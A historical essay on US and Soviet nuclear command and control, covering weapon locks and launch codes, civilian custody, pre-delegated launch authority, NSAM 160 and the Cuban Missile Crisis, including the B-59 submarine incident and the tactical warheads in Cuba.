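A lock that opens with a code inside the launch order does little to weaken the "always" requirement as long as the order arrives, since the crew has to receive that message anyway. But if no message arrives because the country's leaders are dead, the lock prevents the crew from retaliating on its own judgment. Without a lock, the crew might still do so, and an enemy would have to allow for that. Choosing crew procedure over locks therefore left open a form of retaliation that official policy did not authorize.

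In 1997 the Navy was planning to add coded controls to its ballistic missile submarines, so that crews would need a code from outside the vessel to launch, much as Minuteman crews had since 1977. The Cold War was over, and there was less fear that a surprise attack would stop Washington from sending launch orders. That made it easier to accept a greater risk that an authorized launch would fail.

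### Were the Minuteman codes set to zeros?

Blair claimed in a 2004 essay that the Air Force had set the code for unlocking Minuteman missiles to 00000000 because it worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorized one. Congress asked about the claim after press reports repeated it. The Air Force replied that no code of eight zeros had ever enabled a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

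Blair (2015) responded by citing the crews' manuals. Each control center had a panel with eight thumbwheels, which the manual in force in June 1973 says are set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". Its launch checklist has a step for turning the panel's switch to "enable" but none for entering a code. Blair adds that he and thousands of other officers also left the wheels at zero for launch procedures. The March 1978 manual adds a step in which a crew member inserts an unlock code before turning the switch.

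Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 attributes the change to the command's wish for a smaller, cheaper force of launch officers, who would have to serve more often. To make this bearable, the command planned to let one officer sleep during a shift, which the two-person rule did not allow. To compensate, engineers removed the unlock code from the control center, and from then on it came in the launch order. Blair writes that crews had long been sleeping on shift anyway and that the Air Force had ignored it.

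Both Blair and the Air Force could be right. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch released a "secure code" to the next panel. The working code may therefore have been stored in the equipment, with the zeros only the resting position of the wheels, and the Air Force could then correctly deny that eight zeros had ever been the code. But the 1977 history describes taking the code out of the control center, so until then it had been in there with the crew. Blair's main point still holds, because the two officers did not need anyone outside to supply the code, whatever its digits were.

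Blair's evidence is weaker in other places. He saw the system firsthand for only two years. For the 1960s he relies on the checklists, in which he found no mention of an unlock code before 1978. The manuals also don't record why the Air Force chose the arrangement. Bellovin criticizes Blair for confusing PALs, which are inside the warhead, with controls on the missile that carries it. But he says he isn't particularly surprised by the zeros, because the Pentagon was very worried that locks would block a valid launch. That makes the motive plausible but doesn't prove it. Blair's general outlook also matters. In *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) challenges the official story that presidents held the weapons under firm control.

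The idea of a lock was much older than 1977. *Permissive Link for Minuteman*, a government paper in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, dates from August 1963, less than a year after the first missiles went on alert. If Blair is right about the intervening years, officials had discussed an outside code for 14 years before crews needed one to launch, and they finally introduced it as part of a plan to save money.

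The change had drawbacks on both the always and never sides. An officer who is asleep can't catch a colleague's mistake, so the new lock came with a weaker two-person rule, a deliberate version of the overcompensation that Sagan warned about. The lock was still clearly better at stopping a crew that wanted to launch without orders, because the crew could not supply the code even if all its members agreed. On the always side, Minuteman crews now depended on someone with the code surviving to send it.

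### Designs and daily practice

The engineering records describe separate safety and use-control switches and codes split between two people, which is good evidence that the designers meant to prevent both accidents and misuse. The records are also good evidence of what the equipment could do when it worked as designed. Maintenance files, inspection reports and the accounts of people who were there are needed to establish whether units installed the equipment, left it switched on and followed the procedures.

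The B61-5, a bomb for aircraft supporting NATO, shows how a weapon on alert can differ from its design. It was the first American weapon with the improved safety system that used strong links. But the aging F-4 fighters that carried it on alert had no equipment to send one of the required signals in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send the signal as late as possible, when it entered the PAL code. Instead, when the Air Force loaded the bomb, it bypassed the strong link that needed the signal. This made the F-4s ready sooner, but they stood alert with one of the bomb's two safety features disabled, which a drawing of the bomb would not show.

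Stevens knew of no procedure at the time, and perhaps none when he wrote, for confirming that units had promptly installed the safety kits that Sandia sent out. A periodic safety review would eventually show whether they had, usually years later. Stevens worked for Sandia, which designed the kits, so he had reason to blame the services for delays, but the Goldsboro bombs support his account.

According to a 1962 Minuteman manual that Blair cites, a certain alarm meant that about half of the conditions for launch had been met, and one more error or malfunction could start a countdown. The manual's remedy would hold off a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, he writes, crews could only park a truck on the silo lid so that it would fall in and crush the missile if the lid opened. They did this several times during the Cold War after false signs of a launch. Blair also obtained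 a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013, ranging from equipment faults to deliberate violations of safety rules. The total is hard to interpret because units that report faults more thoroughly will look worse.

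## Declassified policy: how the United States came to favor negative control

Engineers designed the locks and switches, but presidents, members of Congress and generals decided which weapons would have them and who would hold the codes. Declassified policy papers record who asked for each restraint and who resisted it. Presidents often tightened control over some weapons while loosening it over others, and Kennedy did both within a few weeks.

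### Who should hold the bombs

President Truman imposed the earliest restraint on the day after the attack on Nagasaki, when he ordered the military to use no more atomic bombs (Wellerstein 2025, *The Most Awful Responsibility*). Congress later rejected a bill that would have let serving officers run the new atomic agency. Instead, it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the weapons to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission but let the president transfer them to the military.

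The US Department of Defense's once-secret *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) quotes a 1948 law review article on why people wanted civilian control. Some feared that senior officers would abuse the bomb. Scientists expected military managers to be arbitrary and uncomprehending. A few thought that men with authoritarian training would not answer to the public. All of them distrusted the military as an institution, and none of these reasons concerned the danger of one airman acting alone.

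The armed forces soon asked for the bombs. In November 1947 General Brereton, chairman of the committee linking the military with the commission, wrote to the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, that the forces could not be ready to use the weapons unless they held them. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the weapons were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. Brereton also sought support from the Army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, and the secretaries of the Army and the Navy, but only the Navy gave it.

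The technical argument against a transfer weakened during 1948. The military trained more technicians, and by mid-April the two sides had arranged to hand the weapons over quickly in an emergency. In May, Donald Carpenter, Brereton's civilian successor, concluded that the military could now do everything custody required except the inspections that led to better designs. He suggested that the commission's scientists could have access to the weapons for those inspections.

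James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, brought a formal request for custody to the White House on July 21, 1948, a few weeks after the Soviet Union had blockaded Berlin. The Joint Chiefs and all three service secretaries supported him. Most of his arguments belong on the always side. He said that divided control could cause confusion and failure to act in a surprise attack, and that crews needed to handle a weapon before they could rely on it. He also wanted to spread the bombs out so that aircraft could deliver them promptly.

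Lilienthal answered that the bomb had diplomatic consequences no other weapon had, so its custody was a question of national policy. According to his notes, *Meeting with the President* (1948), he reminded Truman that the president could transfer the weapons whenever he judged that an emergency required it. Stuart Symington, the secretary of the Air Force, then compared the military to salesmen who learn about a product's faults on the road. Truman replied, in Lilienthal's account, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he had refused the request.

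Lilienthal was a party to the dispute and enjoyed his opponents' embarrassment, so his diary is not a neutral source. But a separate one-page record of the meeting, *Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), matches his diary on the main point. Truman said responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he intended to keep it.

The decision on custody left open who could order the bomb's use. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, had raised that question in May 1948 and suggested that the Joint Chiefs might give the order. In September, the National Security Council reserved that decision to the president in NSC-30. The paper also addressed the always side of the dilemma by avoiding any promise not to use the bomb, for fear that Soviet doubts about American willingness would invite an attack.

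Truman had refused to give the military custody of nuclear weapons, but the Department of Defense gained full custody of those at its own storage sites in 1959 and of the rest in 1966–67. By then the stockpile had grown from a few bombs at a few American sites to thousands of weapons at hundreds of locations worldwide. Sealed weapons had also undermined civilian custody, because a custodian could no longer hold back the core while the rest of the bomb stood ready with the aircraft. Civilian custody, the strictest American safeguard against unauthorized use, was therefore disappearing several years before the military had any coded locks to replace it.

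Custody rules still separated some units from their weapons inside the United States. In 1969 state National Guard units manned more than half of the country's active air-defense missile sites. Guardsmen were not Department of Defense employees and could not have custody of nuclear warheads, so a federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead.

### Eisenhower's advance authority

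Curtis LeMay, who commanded Strategic Air Command (SAC), argued in 1950 that senior officers had to be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington and left no president to ask. In 1957 he went further and told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. He would then be making the president's decision while the president was still alive.

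By then Eisenhower was president, and his administration's policy was to treat nuclear weapons as part of the ordinary arsenal, close to the opposite of what Truman had told Symington. A February 1957 draft of the *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, included in *The President and the Bomb*, repeats that policy and adds that the president would determine any advance authority to use the weapons. Eisenhower had already given such authority for air defense over US territory. Commanders planned to fire thousands of nuclear weapons at Soviet bombers, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

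Eisenhower approved a broader authorization in May 1957, and officials spent more than two years writing the instructions that put it into effect. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) reports that commanders with no time or means to reach the president could use nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack on the United States, a submarine's launch of missiles at it, or a major attack, even a non-nuclear one, on large American forces abroad. If Soviet tanks had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany, the US commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. His authority lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor.

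Eisenhower also did the most to limit the authority he was giving. In June 1958 he said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that speed might require more delegation. In December he insisted that senior commanders get his approval before passing the authority down, for example to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe. He edited the drafts and told Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to make sure in person that the commanders all understood them the same way.

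Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that the instructions would leak and that allies would then restrict American nuclear weapons on their territory or expel American forces. Eisenhower answered that only six or seven commanders would read them, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to no one.

In September 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, summarized the instructions then in force, which were essentially Eisenhower's. The National Security Archive published the summary, which sets out how much each commander could do:

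- Senior commanders could fire at military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers, without consulting anyone.
- In other cases they had to make every effort to reach the president that was "consistent with the preservation" of their command.
- If Soviet strategic forces had attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president, SAC's commander was to order an attack on Soviet territory.
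- Commanders abroad could strike the forces attacking them, but not Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.

Bundy wrote this while Johnson was campaigning for election against Barry Goldwater, who had spoken publicly about pre-delegation. Johnson had denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

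### The case for pre-delegation and its flaw

Feaver and Geers give the argument for Eisenhower's choice to pre-delegate authority. If commanders already have their orders, an enemy gains much less by killing the president or cutting him off. The retaliation is also legal, because the president approved it beforehand. An alternative is to let command pass to the secretary of defense and then to the highest-ranking officers, but they doubt that civilian leaders would accept this or that the Supreme Court would uphold it. If communications kept failing and recovering, several people could also each believe they were in charge. With pre-delegation, the president can set conditions as narrow as he likes and take back control once he is in touch again. It also costs almost nothing, whereas a communications network that could survive any attack would be ruinously expensive.

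The flaw is that a commander equipped to act without Washington can also give an invalid order that looks valid. A lock whose code only the president holds would remove that danger, but it would also stop the commander in the situation the plan exists for. Feaver and Geers think the risk is tolerable if commanders act with complete integrity. LeMay's remark about Soviet aircraft shows why that is a lot to ask even of a loyal officer. He had his own view of when war had begun, and he might have acted on it before a president would have.

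They raise practical problems too. An enemy has to know something about the arrangement to be deterred by it, but if he knows too much he can work out how to defeat it. Authority should return to the president as soon as communications recover, which would be hard to arrange during a nuclear war. They find the case stronger for air-defense weapons, which are useful for only a few minutes and explode mostly over American and Canadian territory. An unauthorized shot there would be less likely to start a war than one that landed in the Soviet Union.

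Pre-delegation can coexist with locks, because they apply to different people. A president can give advance authority and the codes to a general while keeping the codes from the thousands of soldiers who handle the weapons. American policy in the 1960s roughly combined the two.

### RAND and the NATO bases

The proposal to put locks on weapons came from close to the military. In October 1958 Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, wrote *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*. It proposed locks on the weapons and wider use of sensors that keep a warhead from firing outside the conditions of proper use. *The President and the Bomb* calls it a key document in the history of American nuclear safety. In a recollection reproduced by the blog Isegoria, in *Nuclear Explosion*, a former RAND analyst, apparently Iklé, says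 that before 1957 one man with access to a weapon could have set it off. That is hard to reconcile with Stevens's account of the early bombs, whose cores were kept separate from the rest of the weapon. The danger he describes is much more consistent with the sealed weapons that came later.

The state of American weapons in Europe led the government to adopt locks, which Kennedy ordered almost four years after Iklé's study. By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces, nominally under the control of American custodians. That November and December, five members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, led by Chet Holifield, visited more than fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries from Britain to Turkey. The acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission went with them, as did scientists from the weapons laboratories, including Harold Agnew.

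In a letter to Kennedy the following February, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) called the custody system "fictional" and warned of unauthorized use and accidental detonation. Holifield later said that for all practical purposes the United States had turned its weapons over to friendly nations. He worried about unstable governments, Communist infiltration and what he called a "Colonel's Revolt", in which allied officers would seize the weapons. One base could reach General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander near Paris, only by commercial telephone. The base therefore had a problem with "always" too, because a valid order might not have reached it.

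Committee members who felt ignored by the Defense Department had a reason to find it careless. The same letter included complaints that the department had withheld information the committee was legally entitled to and had made arrangements with allies outside the Atomic Energy Act. Still, the commission's acting chairman had been on the trip and reviewed the report, and the laboratory scientists helped write it.

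### What Kennedy ordered in June 1962

Kennedy left the weapons overseas and decided to resume sending nuclear weapons to allied forces. His officials told the committee about the decision on May 1, 1962, according to the record of the meeting, *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962). Four weeks later his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him a paper on locks. Kennedy approved its most extensive option on June 6 in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), usually known as NSAM 160.

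Wiesner listed four possible purposes of a lock, in order of technical difficulty. It could stop a single psychotic person, or satisfy the legal and political requirement for American control. It could prevent unauthorized use by "our own or allied military forces" during high tension or combat. It could also make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it. He thought existing measures partly served the first purpose, and that the last would require weapons that destroyed themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock.

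Wiesner worked out how fast the government could install the available equipment, and at what cost, under five plans, but he did not recommend a purpose for it.

| Plan | Weapons covered | Finished by | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | June 1963 | About $3 million |
| 2 | All weapons for allied NATO forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | About $8 million |
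| 3 | Plan 2 plus those for British systems based in Britain | December 1963 | About $10 million |
| 4 | Plan 3 plus US weapons committed to NATO, except those on US systems based in Britain | March 1964 | About $15 million |
| 5 | Plan 4 plus US weapons based in Britain and on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | About $23 million |

Most of the difference in cost between the third and fifth plans came from locking weapons that American forces would fire. If Kennedy had only wanted to keep allies from using American weapons, he could have chosen the third plan and spent less than half as much. His choice of the fifth is evidence that NSAM 160 was meant to restrain the American military as well as its allies.

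Kennedy's reasons are less clear, because NSAM 160 does not give any. Unauthorized use by American troops in combat was on Wiesner's list. But the administration also wanted to avoid treating allies worse than its own forces, and the order told the secretary of defense to consult the State Department about the political problems of having both kinds of weapon in Europe. Holifield complained that officials cared too much about this "uniformity". He said that after they decided not to give two-stage weapons to allied alert aircraft, they removed them from American alert aircraft too. American units in Europe may therefore have received locks partly to avoid offending allies.

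The order also left open who would hold the codes, and the value of the locks depended on that. Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold them, and that if the American custodian with the unit did, the weapons would be as ready as they already were. A lock used this way would still stop an allied pilot acting alone, but it would do little to stop the custodian.

Kennedy's order applied only to weapons for NATO commands, not to SAC's bombers and missiles in the United States, the Polaris submarines outside NATO command or weapons in the Pacific. It therefore required locks on artillery shells and short-range missiles near the front, but not on the weapons that could do the most damage to the Soviet Union. The forward weapons were easier to capture and were the ones the committee had inspected.

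### Resistance from the Joint Chiefs and from Congress

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, explained the military's objections that September at a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). He accepted that locks were useful in some places, but the chiefs did not want the government to rush them onto weapons that only Americans held, and perhaps did not want them there at all. He said American forces could be "disarmed in effect" if a device kept commanders from using their weapons. He expected communications to be poor in a nuclear war and did not want weapons to be useless because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters.

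Wiesner had tried to answer this objection in advance. He argued that whoever sent the order to fire could send the combination with it, and that in an emergency the president could release the combinations to the custodians in the field. But Lemnitzer was worried that a headquarters might disappear before it could send the order or the combination. Guarding against that means releasing the codes before it is certain that they are needed, which amounts to a small act of pre-delegation, with the same risks.

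Holifield agreed with the general. His committee had asked for locks because of its concerns about weapons in allied hands, and he thought the administration had gone further than the committee expected. He believed locks on American-crewed ships might cause delay for no benefit. The committee wrote to Kennedy to warn against putting locks on every type of weapon before anyone had experience operating the locks. The most influential advocates of locks in Congress therefore wanted them for weapons held by allies, and the White House was almost alone in pressing for them on weapons held by American forces.

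The administration went ahead with the locks in Europe. A March 1963 memorandum, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, gave the program top priority, according to *The President and the Bomb*. The program moved slowly outside Europe. In August 1963 the Defense Department postponed a decision on locks for Minuteman until it had a feasibility report, according to the same source's entry on *Permissive link for Minuteman*. SAC accepted an outside code for the missile only in 1977, when doing so saved money, and the Navy was planning codes for its submarines only in 1997, after the Soviet threat had receded. The military's argument for the always side had delayed codes on its most important weapons for decades.

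### What happened to the advance authority

In October 1968 Johnson's advisers proposed narrowing the instructions for nuclear use if the president was dead or missing. The existing plan, which Feaver and Geers describe, provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. The advisers wanted commanders to be able to respond against only one of them, and to answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. The second change would have removed the exception Eisenhower had left for using nuclear weapons first in Europe.

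According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held some advance authority to use nuclear weapons between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, and in 1976 the government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of it. If it did, the change came a year before Minuteman crews began to depend on an outside code, and the mid-1970s would be when control over American land-based missiles shifted most clearly toward "never". But the only evidence for the revocation is one report of a plan, and declassified papers from the 1980s show that war planners were still discussing pre-delegation as a way to deal with decapitation.

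Other parts of the record are still secret. In the published version of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, one sentence begins by describing a confirmed nuclear attack on the United States when the SAC commander has no contact with the Joint Chiefs, but the part that would tell him what to do is missing. The Joint Chiefs' matching *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* has similar gaps, but it tells the Atlantic commander to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

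When the government released Eisenhower's instructions in 2001, the Defense Department apparently resisted full disclosure because some of the text related to current war plans. In 1998, unnamed sources had said that some pre-delegation still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. Feaver and Geers wrote in 2017 that the public did not know whether it did. American commanders may therefore still hold some advance authority to use nuclear weapons, which limits how confidently anyone can describe the United States as favoring negative control.

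### Whose preference was it?

Civilians mostly drove the preference for negative control and imposed it on the military. Truman refused a unanimous request from the service chiefs and secretaries for custody of nuclear weapons. A congressional committee later exposed weak custody in Europe, and Kennedy ordered locks on American weapons there despite doubts from the Joint Chiefs and the same committee. From 1948 to 1962, the chiefs objected consistently, fearing that a safeguard would leave their forces unable to fight after a surprise attack.

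But civilians also took the largest step in the other direction when Eisenhower approved pre-delegation, which Kennedy and Johnson left in place. The military was also not uniformly opposed to restraint. The Air Force's research institute made the first proposal for locks, and SAC required its bombers to turn back if they received no further orders. Eisenhower, who edited the instructions carefully, had spent his career in the Army. According to the Defense Department's history, disputes over readiness and safety arose inside the department as well as with the commission.

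The surviving papers may exaggerate the division. Most come from the White House, the commission and Congress, whose officials had reason to record the military's objections when overruling them. An officer who quietly thought locks were sensible would have left fewer records. Even so, Lemnitzer spoke for the chiefs, who had unanimously supported Forrestal's request. There is good evidence that the military's leaders did not seek the main restraints, but much weaker evidence on whether officers came to value them later.

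### One person at the top

Truman reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself to keep it from the generals. As a result, the president alone can order a launch, although two people must turn keys in a silo to carry it out. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described his role to Congress in 2021 in a memorandum that the Congressional Research Service cites. He said he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. He would join the conference that authenticated the president's order and make sure the president understood its implications, but he had no power to withhold consent.

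Some analysts think critics overstate the president's freedom to order a nuclear strike. *The President (Probably) Isn't Going To Nuke Anything This Week* (2021), from the Washington research institute CNAS, rejects the idea that presidents can use nuclear weapons however they want. Officers have a duty to refuse an unlawful order, and an order for an unprovoked strike outside a crisis would probably prompt questions. This protection is weakest in a crisis, when a mistaken order is most likely, because with missiles reportedly on the way, officers would have only minutes to consider the law and little reason to think the order was illegal.

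*A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), examines each president's experience with the command system and how presidents have used this power. It found that most were horrified by the plans for nuclear war, especially total war. Many made nuclear threats, to deter an opponent or force it to act, but they tried to avoid using the weapons. They consulted their advisers and did not always follow the advice.

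The last finding can count for or against sole authority. In 1948 Truman kept the bombs in civilian hands by overruling his military advisers, who were unanimous in wanting the weapons ready. A president with that power could also ignore generals who urge caution. The record of past presidents is reassuring about the kind of person who has held the office, but there have been few of them, and none had to decide after a confirmed nuclear attack on the country. The Federation of American Scientists lists Kennedy's use of strong painkillers among its reasons for concern, which suggests that the good record may be partly luck.

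Reformers have proposed requiring the president to get someone else's approval to use nuclear weapons. One bill would bar a president from using them first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Other proposals would require the agreement of a cabinet member or congressional leaders. According to a CSIS brief, the main objection is that limits on the president could delay the response to an imminent attack and make allies and enemies doubt American threats. Forrestal's request for custody and Lemnitzer's testimony on locks relied on the same reasoning.

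Delay matters much less if the United States would use nuclear weapons first, because no enemy warheads are in the air. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* therefore describes limits on a first strike as possible and changes to retaliation policy as unlikely. The hard case is a president who believes an enemy is about to fire and wants to strike first. The president would consider the decision urgent, but a second person might reasonably ask for the evidence.

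Blair (2020) went further in *Loose cannons*, proposing to remove first use and launch on warning from the president's options, change the chain of command, and build a command system that could survive an attack and still order retaliation. With such a system, nobody would have to decide within minutes, and there would be time to consult a second person. It would be expensive, and it would work only if the leaders or their successors also survived. Eisenhower had given his commanders authority in advance because leaders might not survive.

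## Case study: who had to consent in the Cuban Missile Crisis

Rules about who may order nuclear use matter most when the people who hold the weapons cannot reach their leaders, or believe that war has already begun. Both happened in October 1962. After American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island on October 22. Six days later Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In between, officers on both sides made decisions about nuclear weapons without either leader's knowledge. Writers often cite the crisis as proof that requiring more than one person's agreement prevents nuclear war, usually because of events on one submarine.

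### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay, in the Arctic, on October 1, bound for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried one nuclear torpedo, though the US Navy did not know this when it hunted them. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull.

Valentin Savitsky was the captain of B-59. Ivan Maslennikov, its deputy political officer, represented the Communist Party on board. Vasily Arkhipov, who held the same naval rank as Savitsky, was chief of staff of the brigade to which all four submarines belonged.

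By October 27 an American carrier group had surrounded B-59 and was waiting for its batteries to run down. The ships dropped small practice depth charges as a signal to surface. Three days earlier, Washington had sent Moscow a notice that four or five "harmless explosive sound signals" meant a submarine should come up. The Soviet captains later said the notice never reached them. John Peterson, a retired US Navy captain who took part in the hunt, acknowledged 40 years later that the charges might have sounded very different inside the submarine.

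In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team, compared being inside to sitting in a metal barrel while someone beat it with a sledgehammer. Only the emergency lights worked, the temperature was 45 to 50 °C, and men on duty fainted one after another in the foul air. After about four hours, something stronger than the earlier charges exploded. Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow, ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have started and that he would sink the Americans even if his own crew died. He then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not mention a vote or record what Arkhipov told the captain.

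Arkhipov placed the danger later, when the submarine had surfaced. In a talk in Moscow, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (Arkhipov, 1997), he described American planes flying 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower and firing more than 300 cannon shells. He said that if Savitsky had ordered an emergency dive after the first burst, nobody below would have asked whether the plane had been firing at the boat or beside it, and added, "That is war." But a searchlight had blinded Savitsky, and by the time he could see again, it was clear that the shells were going past. Arkhipov mentioned nuclear weapons only when he referred to a newspaper headline that he resented, and he left out his own part.

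Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a fuller version to the historian Svetlana Savranskaya in 2012, and the National Security Archive published it in 2022. In this version Savitsky, on the tower, thought the war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signaling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him.

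| Witness | Where he was | When the danger came | What became of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | On B-59, below | Before it surfaced | Savitsky gave it to the torpedo officer, then changed his mind |
| Arkhipov | On B-59's tower | After it surfaced | He describes no order, only a dive that might have led to war |
| Ketov | On another submarine | After it surfaced | It never reached the torpedo officer |

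The Archive writes that Orlov, Ketov and two more of B-59's officers confirm that Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the torpedo, but their accounts differ. In Orlov's published recollections, the submarine is already submerged when Savitsky calls for the torpedo. The difference affects how close the crew came to firing, because in Orlov's version the order reached the officer who could prepare the weapon, while in Ketov's it got no further than the stairway. There may have been two outbursts, but none of these men describes both. American deck logs confirm that B-59 came up on the evening of October 27 after the practice charges, but they are not evidence of what its officers said to one another.

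### Was there a three-person rule?

In the popular version, three officers had to agree before B-59 could fire, and Arkhipov alone refused, but accounts differ on the details. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) has three officers voting and Arkhipov vetoing the idea. An earlier post on the same blog (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) describes a "private compact" among the three, which would mean they made up the arrangement themselves. According to The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020), the consent of the captain and the political officer would normally have been enough, and Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be aboard.

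The accounts of the men who were there do not support any of these. Orlov describes Savitsky consulting two colleagues, but a captain may do that without being required to. The oral instructions went to the captains. The passage Arkhipov quoted from the battle instructions for conventional weapons allowed a commander to fire if the head of the navy ordered it or an enemy attacked him, and it did not require anyone else's consent. Russia has not declassified its papers on the operation, so a written rule for the nuclear torpedo may still turn up. On the present evidence, there was no three-person rule, and Savitsky chose to ask for advice.

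Other people still had to act before the crew could fire the torpedo. The officer assigned to it had to assemble it for battle, which gave him a chance to delay or object, but there is no evidence in the accounts that he had a right to refuse.

Arkhipov's presence was partly chance. Orlov recalled that officers from the brigade's headquarters sailed on the submarines, so having a senior staff officer aboard was part of the plan, but none of the accounts suggests that anyone put Arkhipov on B-59 to watch over the torpedo. He was useful because he held the same rank as Savitsky, the captain, but was not responsible for the boat. In Ketov's version, he was also still on the tower after Savitsky had turned to go below, and could see what the Americans were doing.

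Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, drew on interviews and on documents from both sides, and emphasized circumstances rather than one man. She concluded that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once. Consistent with this, the captains claimed in their draft report of December 1962 that an American torpedo missed another submarine, B-36, only because it was diving so fast. Whether or not that is true, a hit would have met the condition in their oral instructions, and Arkhipov was not on B-36.

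Those instructions are an example of pre-delegation, and the B-59 incident shows its weakness. No attack had breached B-59's hull, so Savitsky would have broken his instructions by firing, though he might not have known it. A captain who has heard explosions for hours and nothing from Moscow has to judge for himself whether he is under attack, and the limit on his authority works only if he judges correctly.

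### Who could fire the warheads in Cuba

The Soviet Union had 158 nuclear warheads in Cuba by the time of the blockade, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis*. Of the warheads sent to the island, 98 were tactical weapons meant for use against an invasion: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and six bombs for aircraft (National Security Archive, 2013). American intelligence never found these tactical warheads. If Kennedy had ordered the invasion that his military advisers recommended, the landing force would have met nuclear weapons that its planners had not prepared for.

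General Issa Pliyev commanded the Soviet forces in Cuba. On September 8, 1962, the Defense Ministry in Moscow drafted an order that let local commanders use the tactical weapons if the Americans attacked and the commanders could not reach Moscow. This condition was very close to the one Eisenhower had set for American commanders. Rodion Malinovsky, the defense minister, never signed the draft. *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces* (Malinovsky and Zakharov, 1962), which has the same date, reserved to the Soviet government the decision to send Soviet forces into combat at all.

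Historians disagree about what Pliyev believed he could do. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had orally given commanders the authority to use tactical nuclear weapons before they left. Other Soviet veterans said the same, and the Archive concludes that the troops would most likely have fired these weapons in the first salvo against a landing. In *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, Kramer (1995) maintains that Pliyev never had the authority to use the warheads, or even to release them from storage.

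The cables support Kramer's account, at least for the days of the crisis. On October 22 Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion but left the nuclear warheads out of the preparations. By Kramer's account, Pliyev told Moscow four days later that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles, and he asked for authority to prepare the tactical missiles for launch if an invasion came. Moscow refused both. On October 27 Malinovsky (1962) wrote in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow.

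The Archive takes that cable as a sign that Moscow feared its commanders thought they had permission. But the word "confirm" implies that a ban was already in force, and a general who believed he was free to act would have had little reason to ask. Gribkov could still be right about the oral instructions, since Malinovsky may have given them in the summer and withdrawn them once an invasion looked likely.

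No lock would have stopped Pliyev from using the tactical weapons. Kramer found no technical safeguards on any of the warheads in Cuba, although the Archive believes that the long-range missiles needed codes from Moscow. But custodians stored the tactical warheads apart from their missiles, and Pliyev would have needed cooperation all the way down the chain of command to use them. This would have been a real obstacle for a general acting on a whim, but a much weaker one during an invasion, when soldiers would have expected the order and had little reason to doubt it.

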